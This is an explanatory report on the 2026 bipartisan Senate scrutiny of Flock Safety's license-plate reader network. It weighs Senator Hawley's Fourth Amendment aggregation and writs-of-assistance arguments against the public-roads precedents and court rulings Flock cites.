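# Senators' constitutional privacy arguments against Flock's license-plate camera network

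## The cameras, the Senate inquiry and the legal terms

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that makes automated license plate readers (ALPRs). These cameras photograph passing vehicles, and their software reads the plates and stores each reading with its time and place. Police departments are Flock's best-known customers, but it also markets its products to homeowners' associations, shops, schools and places of worship. Customers can share their readings with one another, so an officer in one town can often search what cameras in other towns recorded. In August and September 2026, US senators of both parties argued that this network threatens rights under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which limits government searches. Flock argues that its cameras photograph only what anyone on a public street can see. Who is right depends partly on what the cameras record and how police use it,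 and partly on what courts mean by "search."

### From the camera to the police search

Flock plate readers photograph passing cars. The camera stores each image briefly, then sends it encrypted to Amazon's cloud servers, according to the November 2025 version of Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*. Software there reads the plate and identifies features such as the vehicle's color and make, according to a Flock Safety product sheet. The resulting record contains pictures of the plate and the vehicle, the plate's number and state, the date and time, the camera's location and a description of the vehicle.

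Police can use Flock's system to look for a car whose plate nobody saw. The searchable features include body type, roof racks, bumper stickers and missing hubcaps, according to *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* (Colwell, 2026), written by a Flock senior vice president. After a driver hit a child in Pinal County, Arizona, deputies ran a description of the vehicle through the system and got a match, the county sheriff told ABC15, a Phoenix television station.

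The system also checks new readings against hot lists of plates, such as those of stolen cars or vehicles that police connect with a missing person. A match triggers a hot-list alert, which automatically notifies police where the car has just passed. Some lists come from national databases such as the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and customers can add their own. The product sheet's sample alerts include one for a known sex offender and one for a suspended student entering a campus. Flock withholds low-confidence readings and advises users to confirm the plate themselves before acting on an alert.

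The system also stores records of cars that match no list. In a historical query, an officer searches stored readings by plate or description to learn where a vehicle has been. Unlike an alert, which concerns a car already on a list, a historical query can concern anyone who drove past a camera. No judge has to approve the search. The software logs the officer's username, the date and time, the stated purpose and the search terms so that the department can audit its staff later.

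Colwell stresses that the cameras do not continuously track a vehicle and that each reading is a single event on one road. That accurately describes one camera, but when a query returns readings from many cameras, sorting them by time gives a partial record of where a car went, with gaps where there were no cameras.

Accounts differ on how much data a single query can search. Figueroa (2026), in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*, describes a database that any law enforcement agency with a Flock contract can use. Colwell describes a more limited system in which each customer owns its data and sharing is off unless the customer turns it on, which the customer can later reverse. If Colwell is right, the reach of a search depends on how many agencies have chosen to share. Agencies can also get data indirectly, through another agency's access. Figueroa notes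 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has had local officers check plates for it, although Flock denies having a contract with the agency.

The retention period, which is how long a reading is kept before deletion, limits how far back a query can look. Flock's November 2025 policy gave a default of 30 days. In August 2026, after months of public criticism, the company announced new defaults, and Colwell now gives the figure as seven days. A customer's contract or local law can still set a longer period. Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, reported in October that Flock still let departments keep data for 30 days in many cases. According to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, many of the August changes will work only if customers enforce them.

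Flock's network is usually said to have more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and to make more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. These figures appear in the letter that opened the Senate inquiry, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), where Hawley presents them as the company's own boast. Hawaii is the state without a camera. If these figures are accurate, each camera makes about 5,500 scans a day on average. The country has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so the average vehicle would be scanned around 70 times a month, though a driver in a city full of cameras will be scanned far more often than one in open country.

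Flock has consistently put its camera count at 120,000, but at least one outside researcher thinks that is too low. On September 23, Joshua Michael published a map showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras in use and about 300,000 connected devices, as Smalley reported. Michael says the data came from a Flock mapping system, which he could query because the company's website had exposed an access token. Part of the gap may come from what each side counts, since Flock also sells video cameras and audio detectors. The lower number is safer to use, though it comes from the company.

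### Whether the images show people

Flock Safety writes of its plate readers in *How Flock Protects*, "It captures vehicles. Not people." In August 2026, the company said its cameras cannot track people or identify drivers, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona man uses truck to bend flock camera in Apache Junction*.

Ross Teeple, the Pinal County sheriff whose deputies had used the system in the hit-and-run case, gave senators a different account on September 23. Some of his constituents worried that the images could identify people, so he asked the company. He said Flock told him the resolution was too low to recognize a person, but he testified that he had been looking at "camera pictures where I could recognize the person." He accused the company of "disinformation" and said he had decided not to continue the county's contract. Flock did not respond to Figueroa's request for comment.

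At the same hearing, Hawley read from a letter in which Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that it is "possible to search for humans" in the company's images. Flock then told the news site Tech Brew that such searches work only on its other cameras, not on its plate readers (Crimmins, 2026, *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*). It said the searches rely on visible details such as shirt color or glasses, not on a biometric template, which is a stored measurement of a face or body that software can match to an identity. Flock also said that it blocks searches by race, skin tone or ethnicity.

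A viewer can recognize someone in a sharp enough photograph without facial recognition software, so its absence does not contradict the sheriff's testimony. His testimony does conflict with what he says Flock told him about resolution, at least for the pictures he saw. It is one witness's account, and it does not show that the software can identify people by their faces.

The dispute probably matters less to the constitutional question than it appears. State registration records tie a plate to an owner, so police can use a plate reading to find the owner's name even when the image shows nobody. A clear picture of the driver would also show who was at the wheel.

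### The Senate inquiry

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. On August 26, 2026, he wrote to Langley that he was investigating how Flock collects, keeps and shares its data, and he asked for documents by September 8. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, lists what he requested, including the company's policies on police access and camera placement, its contracts with local governments, the names of its investors and a list of any known or suspected misuse since 2021. The letter was a request, and to force an answer Hawley would have needed a subpoena, which required the agreement of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership. Flock said it would respond directly to his questions. It also credits its cameras with aiding roughly one million police investigations and helping to find around 10,000 missing people.

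On September 3, Hawley extended the inquiry to three of Flock's competitors, Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon Enterprise, and gave them until September 16 to respond. Flock "does not stand alone in this industry," he wrote in letters to the companies, which his office included in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026). On September 18, he announced a hearing for the following Wednesday, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026). He invited the chief executives of all four companies.

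None of them came. A Verkada spokesperson said that its chief executive could not attend, and added that Verkada has no national network and that its customers can see only the data in their own systems, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Flock sent the letter that Hawley read aloud. The hearing went ahead on September 23 with five witnesses, whose names are in the notice for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026). Besides Teeple they were:

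- Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver whom police wrongly arrested after a Flock camera photographed her car
- Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice, the public interest law firm behind the lawsuit over the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia
- Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer who had hacked a Flock camera

It was a one-sided panel. Nobody from the industry testified, and the only police witness had given up the product.

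Senators from both parties shared the concern. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the volume of cameras and information was a change from the older use of plate readers to collect tolls. Earlier that week, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, had written to the Justice Department about misuse of plate data and oversight of the federal money that pays for the cameras.

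On September 30 Hawley announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act, which would set federal limits on the cameras. Smalley reported that Hawley introduced the bill that day, but in the announcement, published in the *Press Releases* of Senator Josh Hawley's office, he promised to introduce it. According to Hawley's office, Flock had already agreed in its letter that Congress should create a federal framework. On October 2 Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a broader bill. The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) puts the number of bills on plate readers in Congress by November 10 at nine or more. Smalley was unsure whether congressional leaders would make time for a vote in the session after the November elections, but expected the issue to return in 2027.

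### The Fourth Amendment and its terms

The Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791, has two parts. The first gives people a right to be "secure" from unreasonable searches and seizures, both of themselves and of their "houses, papers, and effects." The second requires every warrant to be based on probable cause, supported by oath, and to describe in particular the place to search and the persons or things to seize.

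A warrant is a judge's prior written permission to search. To get one, police must show probable cause, which means facts that make it reasonable to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime, or that a person they want to arrest committed one. Probable cause requires more than a hunch but much less than proof. A warrant must also be particular, which rules out the kind of general permission to search that British officials had used in the colonies and that the amendment's drafters wanted to prevent.

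The Fourth Amendment does not define a search. Under Fourth Amendment law, a search is a government act that intrudes on a protected interest. It must be reasonable, which usually means that police need a warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies and consent. If an act is neither a search nor a seizure, the amendment does not limit it, and police may do it to anyone without a reason. Whether the amendment limits historical queries therefore depends on how courts classify them, and courts could in principle treat a query differently from the earlier photograph.

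The main test comes from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case. FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning in illegal bets from a public telephone booth in Los Angeles. Without a warrant, they attached a listening device to the outside of the booth and recorded his side of the calls. Under the older approach, this was not a search because the agents had not physically entered the booth. The Court held that it was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and Katz had been entitled to assume that the government was not listening to his call.

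Justice John Marshall Harlan, in a separate opinion, turned the idea into the test that courts have used since. A person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in something if the person actually expects privacy in it and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. When the government intrudes on such an expectation, it carries out a search.

*Katz* does not settle the question of plate readers, and each side can find support in it. Katz stood in a glass-walled booth where any passer-by could see him, but he still had a right to privacy in what he said. The Court also wrote that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" gets no protection, and drivers have to display their plates. Flock takes the second view, describing its images in its policy as coming from public areas "where there is no reasonable expectation of privacy." A court would have to decide whether that legal position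 also covers weeks of stored readings.

The Fourth Amendment also binds only the government and private people or companies acting as its agents. It first restrained only federal officials, but the Supreme Court later applied it to states and cities, including local police, through the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. A homeowners' association that photographs every car at its gate for its own purposes therefore does not violate the Fourth Amendment. A police officer who later looks through those photographs is a government actor, so the amendment applies if a court would call the officer's review a search.

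## What the senators argue

In the best-known line of the Senate inquiry, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Flock on August 26 that Americans "do not surrender their privacy rights when they drive to work," take their children to school or go to church. Few would disagree, partly because he did not specify which rights he meant. He was more exact in the next sentence of the letter, as published by his office, where he wrote that the Supreme Court has recognized that a "comprehensive, retrospective record of a person's movements" differs in kind from ordinary observation in public. His legal complaint is therefore about the stored trail of readings and what police can learn from it, and a single photograph of a car on a street would not support it.

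### The line and its legal source

A footnote to the sentence about movements cites pages 309–10 of *Carpenter v. United States*, which held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history. Chief Justice John Roberts, for whom Hawley once clerked, wrote the opinion. The line about driving to work echoes the opinion, which says on page 310 that a person "does not surrender all Fourth Amendment protection by venturing into the public sphere."

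Hawley's letter leaves out the word "all." Two days later, in *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, an op-ed for The Daily Wire, Hawley (2026) restored it, writing that Americans do not surrender "all their privacy rights every time they leave the house." This version is easier to defend because the word allows for people giving up some protection when they go out. A driver can hardly object when a neighbor or a patrol officer notices the car outside a church, but may still object when police pull up a list of everywhere the car has been.

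The sentence about the Supreme Court is Hawley's own summary, and it is broader than the ruling in *Carpenter*, which concerned phone records. The letter applies that ruling to roadside cameras without arguing why it should cover them. It also does not cite *Chatrie v. United States*, a newer ruling on location data that the Court issued in June, two months before the letter.

Senator Josh Hawley seems to have dropped the line about work, school and church after August. His September 3 letters to Motorola, Verkada and Axon, which his office also published, copy much of the first letter, including the sentence about the Supreme Court, but replace that line with a complaint that "little-known corporations possess intimate knowledge of Americans' lives." Neither Roll Call nor Figueroa quotes the line in reporting on the September 23 hearing. When Sanders proposed his own bill on October 2, he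 used a similar line in a statement that Smalley quoted: "Dropping your kid off at school? Flock is tracking you."

The September wording is a weaker constitutional argument, because a company does not violate the Fourth Amendment merely by knowing a great deal about drivers. The same problem applies to Hawley's worry, in both sets of letters, that high valuations will push these companies to find new commercial uses for the data. Selling plate readings to an insurer might be a good subject for a privacy statute, but the Fourth Amendment does not apply unless the government is involved.

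### The argument as premises and conclusions

Hawley has not set out his case formally. Assembled from his letters, the op-ed and what senators said at the hearing, it runs roughly like this:

1. A record of a person's past movements reveals far more than an officer could see by watching a street, and people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. (Legal)
2. Flock's network creates such a record, because it pools readings from more than 120,000 cameras into a database that customers can search. (Factual)
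3. Police search that database without a warrant, and nearly all the people in it have done nothing wrong. (Factual)
4. When the government intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, it carries out a search, which usually requires a warrant. (Legal)
5. Police who look up a driver's past movements without a warrant therefore probably violate the Fourth Amendment. (Conclusion from 1 to 4)
6. Congress never authorized the network, and in practice only company policies restrain it. (Political)
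7. Congress should therefore write protections into law. (Conclusion, mainly from 6)

The main legal argument is aggregation, which lawyers also call the mosaic theory. Under this theory, many observations that are harmless alone can together reveal enough to count as a search. Hawley's three destinations illustrate this. One reading near a church reveals little, since the driver may have only turned around in the parking lot. Readings near the same church on four Sundays in a row suggest where the driver worships. Weekday readings may suggest an employer and a child's school, and a break in the pattern may reveal even more.

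A "retrospective" search also differs from tailing a car. To tail a car, an officer has to choose it in advance and spend a shift following it, so police can do this to only a few people. With a historical query, the officer can choose the car afterward, because the cameras have already recorded its movements, along with everyone else's, before anyone had a reason to look. At the hearing, according to Roll Call, Hawley said the network presented a new challenge because billions of its images are searchable, including with AI.

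This argument depends heavily on how far back the query goes. An officer could see about four Sundays with 30 days of readings, but would see only one with the seven-day default that Flock announced in August.

The factual premise about the network is the least well supported. Hawley cites the size of the whole system, but national totals do not show what a query returns for one driver in one town. Calling the network a "national database" also implies that an officer can access most of its readings, which is false if Colwell is right about sharing. A court would want evidence about a particular driver or city.

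The August letter also invokes the Constitution less directly. Hawley wrote that the networks pool data nationally instead of serving "discrete local investigations, as contemplated by our constitutional processes and safeguards." The passage is better read as an objection to when data is collected than to where it is shared, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't require investigations to be local and police departments have long shared evidence across state lines. Police ordinarily collect evidence after a crime, about the people it points to, whereas a pooled database collects data on everyone beforehand.

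Hawley does not go as far as saying that police are breaking the law. Figueroa reports that senators at the hearing called Fourth Amendment violations likely, because agencies can use the data to track movements without a warrant. No other account comes closer to the fifth step, but this is Figueroa's summary, and she does not attribute it to a particular senator.

The claim that "Congress never authorized the network" supports a demand for legislation, because the surveillance system has spread to 49 states without Congress ever debating whether it should exist. The claim does not help to establish a constitutional violation. A private company does not usually need an act of Congress to sell cameras, and a city does not need one to buy them. Congressional approval also would not have made an unreasonable search lawful.

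Hawley adds that the company's internal policies are "in practice, the only safeguards" for hundreds of millions of people. That is too strong, because some states have their own laws on plate readers. New Hampshire, for example, makes police delete most readings within three minutes. His claim is more accurate for drivers in states without such laws.

### Recording people whom nobody suspects

At the hearing, Hawley focused more on the innocence of the people recorded than on how detailed the records are. In remarks that Figueroa quotes, he said the cameras must by now have scanned and logged nearly everyone "as if we are criminals" and without "any reasonable suspicion." Reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, requires specific facts that point to a crime. An officer needs it to stop someone briefly on the street.

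In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026), the ACLU's witness made the same complaint, asking how governments at every level came to track people's vehicles when "virtually none of us are suspected of committing a crime." He told the senators that plate readers have been used in the United States since the late 1990s. He blamed their recent spread on artificial intelligence and on venture capital investors, who needed the business to grow much larger to earn their returns.

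The argument about suspicion is strong in principle, because a free country normally expects the police to have a reason for taking an interest in someone, and the cameras record every passing car. But the Fourth Amendment requires suspicion only for searches and seizures, so an officer may stand on a corner all day and watch people without suspecting any of them. If reading and storing plates is only a more efficient form of that observation, the lack of suspicion does not make it unlawful. The argument therefore depends on the aggregation argument to establish that a search has taken place.

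Governments also routinely keep records on innocent people. Every state has a file of registered vehicles and their owners, and few drivers feel that it treats them as criminals. Hawley would presumably reply that a registration file records who owns a car, while the plate database records where the car went and is used mainly by police. That seems right, but then the real objection is to what the record contains.

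The Supreme Court's rulings on roadblocks partly support Hawley. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court let police stop every driver at a checkpoint to look for drunk driving. Ten years later, in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond*, it rejected checkpoints whose main purpose was to find drugs, because police may not stop drivers without individual suspicion just to look for ordinary crime. Police use plate readers largely for ordinary crime. But a checkpoint is a seizure because it stops the car, and Flock cameras record cars without stopping them. The cases would apply to the cameras only if a court first decided that using them was a search.

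Hawley also spoke of the right to be treated as innocent until proven guilty, and pointed to Lindsey Isaacs, the witness whom police had wrongly arrested. The presumption of innocence is mainly a trial rule that requires the prosecution to prove its case, and it does not stop police from investigating people who turn out to be innocent. Isaacs's case is better evidence of the danger of relying on a camera match than of whether a query is a search, because a network that never made a mistake would raise the same Fourth Amendment question.

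### The writs of assistance

Hawley's op-ed cites a precedent from colonial Boston, where writs of assistance gave customs officers almost unlimited authority to search for smuggled goods. In 1761, Hawley wrote, a lawyer named James Otis challenged the writs in court. The court did not stop them, but John Adams said that American independence was born "then and there." Hawley stressed that Otis objected to authority without limiting rules, not to law enforcement or searches as such. Hawley has the same objection to the cameras.

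A writ of assistance was a court order that told constables and other subjects to help a customs officer. An officer who carried one could enter any house, shop, cellar or warehouse in the daytime to look for smuggled goods, and could break open doors and chests if he met resistance. He did not have to swear that he suspected the owner or tell a judge what he expected to find. One writ covered any number of searches and stayed in force until six months after the king's death. George II died in October 1760, so customs officers in Massachusetts needed new writs, and a group of Boston merchants hired Otis to oppose them. Otis accepted that a judge could issue a special warrant to search a particular building if someone swore that he suspected smuggled goods were there.

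Adams heard the speech as a young lawyer but wrote his famous line about it in 1817, more than fifty years later, so the line is a recollection from old age. The link to the Fourth Amendment does not depend on his account, because the amendment's drafters had the writs in mind, among other general permissions. The Supreme Court retold the story of Otis in *Riley v. California* (2014), when it required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone.

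Much of Hawley's comparison to writs of assistance is accurate. An officer with a Flock login can choose whom to look up without first giving a judge a reason, as a customs officer with a writ could choose whose cellar to enter. The login also remains valid from one case to the next, as the writ did. It can be broader than a writ in one respect, because police can use plate searches to investigate many kinds of crime, while writs covered only smuggled goods.

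Hawley doubts that Flock's prompt for a reason and its log are much of a check, though the writs had no equivalent. He cites a Milwaukee officer who, according to prosecutors, entered "investigation" each time he looked up his girlfriend's plate. Robles (2026) reports in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* that Hawley criticized the makers of plate readers for relying on their police customers to catch wrongdoing themselves.

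The comparison fails because the writs let officers enter people's homes and shops, search private belongings and carry goods away. The Fourth Amendment mentions "houses," and courts protect the home more strongly than anywhere else. A plate reader does not enter or open anything. A merchant whose cellar had been searched would not have thought a sketch of his cart in the street did him the same injury. In his short account, Hawley says the officers could search "anywhere" but does not mention homes, which makes the two cases look more alike than they are.

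The comparison with the writs also assumes that police are conducting a search when they query historical plate-reader data, which is disputed. Nobody in 1761 doubted that the customs officers were searching, and the quarrel was over what permission they needed. The history of the writs is a good argument against open-ended power for anyone who already accepts that a historical query is a search, but it doesn't establish that premise.

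One difference that does favor Hawley is that a driver will normally never learn that an officer has looked up the car, while a merchant knew when officers had come through the door and could complain, as the merchants of Boston did. Hawley wrote that a private citizen, not the system's own audit, caught the officer in the Milwaukee case after looking up his own plate on a public website.

### How the other senators differ

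Durbin agreed with Hawley that something had changed, but described the right more loosely. According to Roll Call, he said that the Constitution does not mention privacy explicitly, but that courts have inferred that it should be protected. That is correct but incomplete. The Fourth Amendment uses the word "secure," and *Katz* made privacy the main test.

Durbin then called for a balance between privacy and security and said that "Congress needs to lead the way." At the same hearing, Hawley spoke of the need to "protect and enforce the Bill of Rights" whatever the technology. The two could vote for the same bill, but their positions have different consequences in court. If a query is a search, police generally need a warrant even when the query would be very useful, and Congress cannot lower that minimum. Durbin's call for balance fits better with rules that Congress might add beyond that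 minimum, or with what Congress could do if the courts decide that a query is not a search.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the cameras could track women in states with strict abortion laws. Hawley shared the concern and extended it to people who attend gun shows. With this much data, he said, "the temptations to use it" would be incredible, "if not irresistible," according to Figueroa. Booker's concern differs from the usual complaint about rogue officers because police enforcing a state's abortion law would be doing their job.

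The argument from temptation concerns what officials might do later. Courts mostly rule on what officials have already done, but the argument is still relevant there. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which involved a thermal camera that police had aimed at a house, the Supreme Court said its rule had to account for more advanced systems then in development.

Britt and Warnock made a much narrower claim. They wrote to the Justice Department that safeguards were necessary against "unauthorized access and abuse," and that federal money for the technology should come with enough oversight to keep it from paying for such abuse, Roll Call reported. Britt told the hearing that in Alabama she had seen the cameras help save people in danger, but also cases of abuse. Knowles (2026), in *Senator Britt pushes for DOJ oversight of Flock cameras*, says she wants to stop misuse by bad actors without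 restricting the technology itself, and that she acted after reports of officers using plate readers to stalk people.

In the quoted parts of their letter, Britt and Warnock treat authorized police use as legitimate and ask the government to prevent other uses. Those requests do not depend on the Fourth Amendment. An audit system that caught every officer who looked up a former partner would give them most of what they asked for. It would not resolve Hawley's constitutional argument, which also applies to a detective who looks up a month of someone's movements for a real case without a warrant. "Bipartisan concern" about Flock therefore covers at least two different complaints, and only Hawley's requires a court to accept the aggregation argument.

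### What Hawley concedes

Hawley is more careful about the law in the op-ed than in his letters. The data "should have Fourth Amendment limits," he wrote, and older statutes may also govern it, "but those are unsettled questions." He added that he did not know whether Flock had broken the law. The letter to Flock two days earlier states what the Supreme Court has recognized and seems to assume, without argument, that it applies to plate readers.

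In the op-ed, the senator argues that courts ought to find warrantless queries unconstitutional, which is easier to support than the claim that they violate the Constitution. This argument also helps his case for legislation, since legislators who think the courts may take years or may rule against drivers have a reason to act now. He wants the rules to cover every company and to stay in force after the current chief executives leave.

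He also concedes that cameras help police recover stolen cars, find missing children and catch fleeing criminals, writing, "I want police to have the tools they need." The letters contain a similar sentence. The concession is compatible with his argument, because much of that work can run on hot-list alerts, which do not require anyone to read through a driver's past movements.

Fleeing criminals are a harder case for Hawley. When a driver hit a child in Pinal County, Arizona, Sheriff Teeple's deputies found a match by searching the system for a description of the vehicle. Requiring a warrant for stored readings could slow such a search, unless the emergency exception applied. In his op-ed, Hawley praises this use of the cameras and asks for "reasonable safeguards," but he does not say whether officers should need a warrant in such a case.

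## The case that reading plates on public roads is not a search

Hawley's constitutional argument works only if a historical query is a search. Flock, the police agencies that have defended the cameras in court and most of the judges who have ruled so far think it is not. They reason that state law requires drivers to display their plates so that others can read them, and that an officer may read any plate and look it up without suspecting the driver of anything. A camera does the same job at one place and one moment. Police may also record what they lawfully see and consult the record later, so in their view looking through stored readings is not a search either.

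Few lawyers would now dispute that an officer may read and check a plate. The disagreement is mainly about the stored readings, on which the precedents are less clear than Flock suggests.

### Reading and checking a plate

Flock Safety's white paper *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025, updated August 2026) calls license plates "public by design." The closest Supreme Court ruling, *New York v. Class* (1986), concerns the vehicle identification number. Police stopped Benigno Class for speeding and driving with a cracked windshield. An officer reached into the car to move papers covering the number on the dashboard and saw a gun under the seat. The Court held that Class had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the number, because federal rules required carmakers to put it where someone outside the car could read it. The Court also wrote that examining the exterior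 of a car is not a search. A plate is an easier case because it is on the outside of the car and exists to identify the car to strangers.

Two federal appeals courts have held that police need no reason to look up a license plate in a database, even though the lookup reveals more than the plate shows. In *United States v. Ellison* (2006), a Michigan officer typed a van's plate into his patrol car's computer and learned that the owner, Curtis Ellison, had an outstanding felony warrant. He stopped the van, arrested Ellison and found two guns. The trial judge excluded the guns because the officer had no good reason to check the plate. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the information on a plate. One judge dissented out of concern that officers could run plates at will. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the majority a year later in *United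 States v. Diaz-Castaneda*. It accepted that officers might abuse the databases, but did not think this risk created a right to privacy in the plate.

These rulings strongly support hot-list alerts, which automate the check that the Michigan officer did by hand. They offer much less support for historical queries, because the officer's computer returned registration and warrant records that the government already held and did not show where the van had been that month.

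### A camera in the officer's place

Several courts have likened a plate reader to an officer writing down plate numbers. In *State v. Simonson*, decided in January 2026, the Washington Court of Appeals called a Flock photograph a "momentary observation" of a vehicle in public view, according to Flock Safety. The court compared taking the photograph to an officer noting a plate and running a routine check.

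A federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, used similar reasoning in November 2026. A defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked the court to exclude evidence from a plate-reader query. Lewis refused, the journalist Sanders (2026) reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Lewis wrote that the system provides "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" on a public road, and that it collects data only when a person drives past a camera. This is accurate, though drivers may have little choice about passing one, since Flock's white paper advises customers to focus on the main roads into and out of an area.

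The system also deletes the vast majority of images without anyone looking at them, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance*. If so, most drivers lose less privacy to any one camera than to a patrol officer who happens to notice them. But police can look up any of those drivers until the system deletes the images.

The obvious objection is that an average Flock camera makes thousands of scans a day, more than any officer could. Defenders of the cameras reply that the Fourth Amendment does not require police to be inefficient. They rely mainly on United States v. Knotts (1983), in which police used a radio beeper to track a drum of chloroform.

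### What *Knotts* decided

In *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case, Minnesota police suspected a man named Armstrong of buying chloroform to make illegal drugs. They arranged with the seller to hide a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container he bought. Officers followed the car carrying it, partly by sight and partly by the signal, but the driver began taking evasive action and they lost him. About an hour later, a monitor in a helicopter picked up the signal again, coming from Leroy Knotts's secluded cabin in Wisconsin. After three days of intermittent surveillance, police got a warrant, searched the cabin and found a drug laboratory.

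Knotts argued that following the beeper had been a search. The Court disagreed, because a person driving on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another." Anyone along the route could have seen the car, where it stopped and where it left the road. The officers had lost sight of it, but this didn't matter because they learned from the beeper only what they could have learned by watching. The Court wrote that police could add to their natural senses with the technology used in this case.

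The ruling helps Flock because it covers a whole journey, which goes further than the cases about a glance at a plate, and because it depends on what an observer could have seen, whether or not anyone was there. A camera at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. records what a passer-by could have seen.

But Knotts had warned that the government's position would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. The Court replied that if such "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different principles applied. Much of the current dispute is over whether Flock's network is such a dragnet.

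The facts of *Knotts* were also narrower than the quotation about public roads suggests. The officers already had a suspect, and they followed one container on one trip, which they could do only as the trip happened. The case therefore supports using technology to follow a suspect's car on a public road, but only indirectly supports looking up the past movements of a car that nobody was following.

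### Whether storing the readings changes anything

Defenders of the cameras answer the aggregation argument by saying that adding up observations that are not searches cannot produce a search. Judge David Sentelle made this point in a 2010 dissent in a GPS tracking case: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." Police have always kept files, and nobody thinks a detective needs a warrant to read ten colleagues' notes on the same car, even though the detective learns more than any of them knew.

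A rule that one reading is not a search but fifty are would also be hard to apply. A judge would have to say where the line is, and an officer cannot know how many readings a query will return before running it. Courts could avoid this uncertainty by limiting the period a query covers instead of the number of results, much as *Carpenter* did with its week of phone records. But any such line would be partly arbitrary, and it is reasonable to prefer that legislators draw it.

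Sentelle's arithmetic is circular because it treats privacy as a quantity that each observation reduces separately. A pattern may reveal something that none of its parts does, as with the four Sunday readings near a church. The detective's file is a better argument, but nobody has ever compiled such a file on most people, because nobody had a reason to spend the time.

Flock makes two arguments about stored readings. The broad one is that nothing a driver does on a public road is private from the police, however many cameras record it. *Simonson* supports this, since by Flock's account the Washington court considered the number of photographs irrelevant. The narrow one is that today's cameras are too few, and the retention period too short, to reveal the whole of anyone's movements. The ruling for the city in the Norfolk case rests on this narrow argument. Flock makes both arguments in the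 same white paper, although the narrow one weakens a little with each camera the company adds. Under the broad one, police would need no warrant even if Flock put a camera on every corner.

Flock also finds support in the Supreme Court's rulings on phones. In *Carpenter*, the Court said it was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras. Goldsticker (2026), who leads Flock's litigation, argues for the company in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology* that *Chatrie* helps too. In that case, the Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained Google's records of where phones had been. Goldsticker points out that the Court contrasted those records, which follow people indoors, with surveillance "confined to public roads." The Court did draw that contrast, but it was explaining why phone records are protected, and the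 case did not involve plate readers. Using plate readers could still be a search even if they are less intrusive than Google's records.

### Flock's list of rulings

In *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* (October 2025), Flock Safety claimed favorable rulings from two federal appeals courts, twenty federal district courts and four state appellate courts. By August 2026, the white paper listed 44 decisions from about 40 courts. A claim that "more than 40 courts" have found no warrant necessary is roughly right as a count, but the list carries less authority than readers might assume from the number.

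Of the 44 cases, 34 are criminal, going by their captions. The defendant in a criminal case usually wants the judge to exclude evidence about one car, so the judge does not have to decide how the whole network affects everyone else. The captions do not show whether the police ran a single lookup or pulled weeks of readings. The other ten cases are civil. At least four of them, the closest to the senators' complaint, challenged a whole camera network, in Norfolk, in Illinois, and in the Florida cities of Marco Island and Coral Gables.

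The courts decided 43 of the 44 cases before June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie*. The exception is *State v. Faile*, which the South Carolina Court of Appeals decided on July 1. Three of the 44 came before *Carpenter*.

Some entries are weaker than they look:

- Flock cites the Ninth Circuit as agreeing with it, but the entry for *United States v. Yang* (2020) is one judge's separate opinion. The majority ruled against Yang because he had kept a rental car past its return date.
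- The Eleventh Circuit's decision, *United States v. Wilcox* (2011), is unpublished, which means that it does not bind later courts.
- The Arizona defendant Sidor appears twice, once for his state appeal and once for his later federal case.
- In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts found that four cameras on two bridges recorded too little to be a search, but warned that enough cameras in enough places could cross the line.

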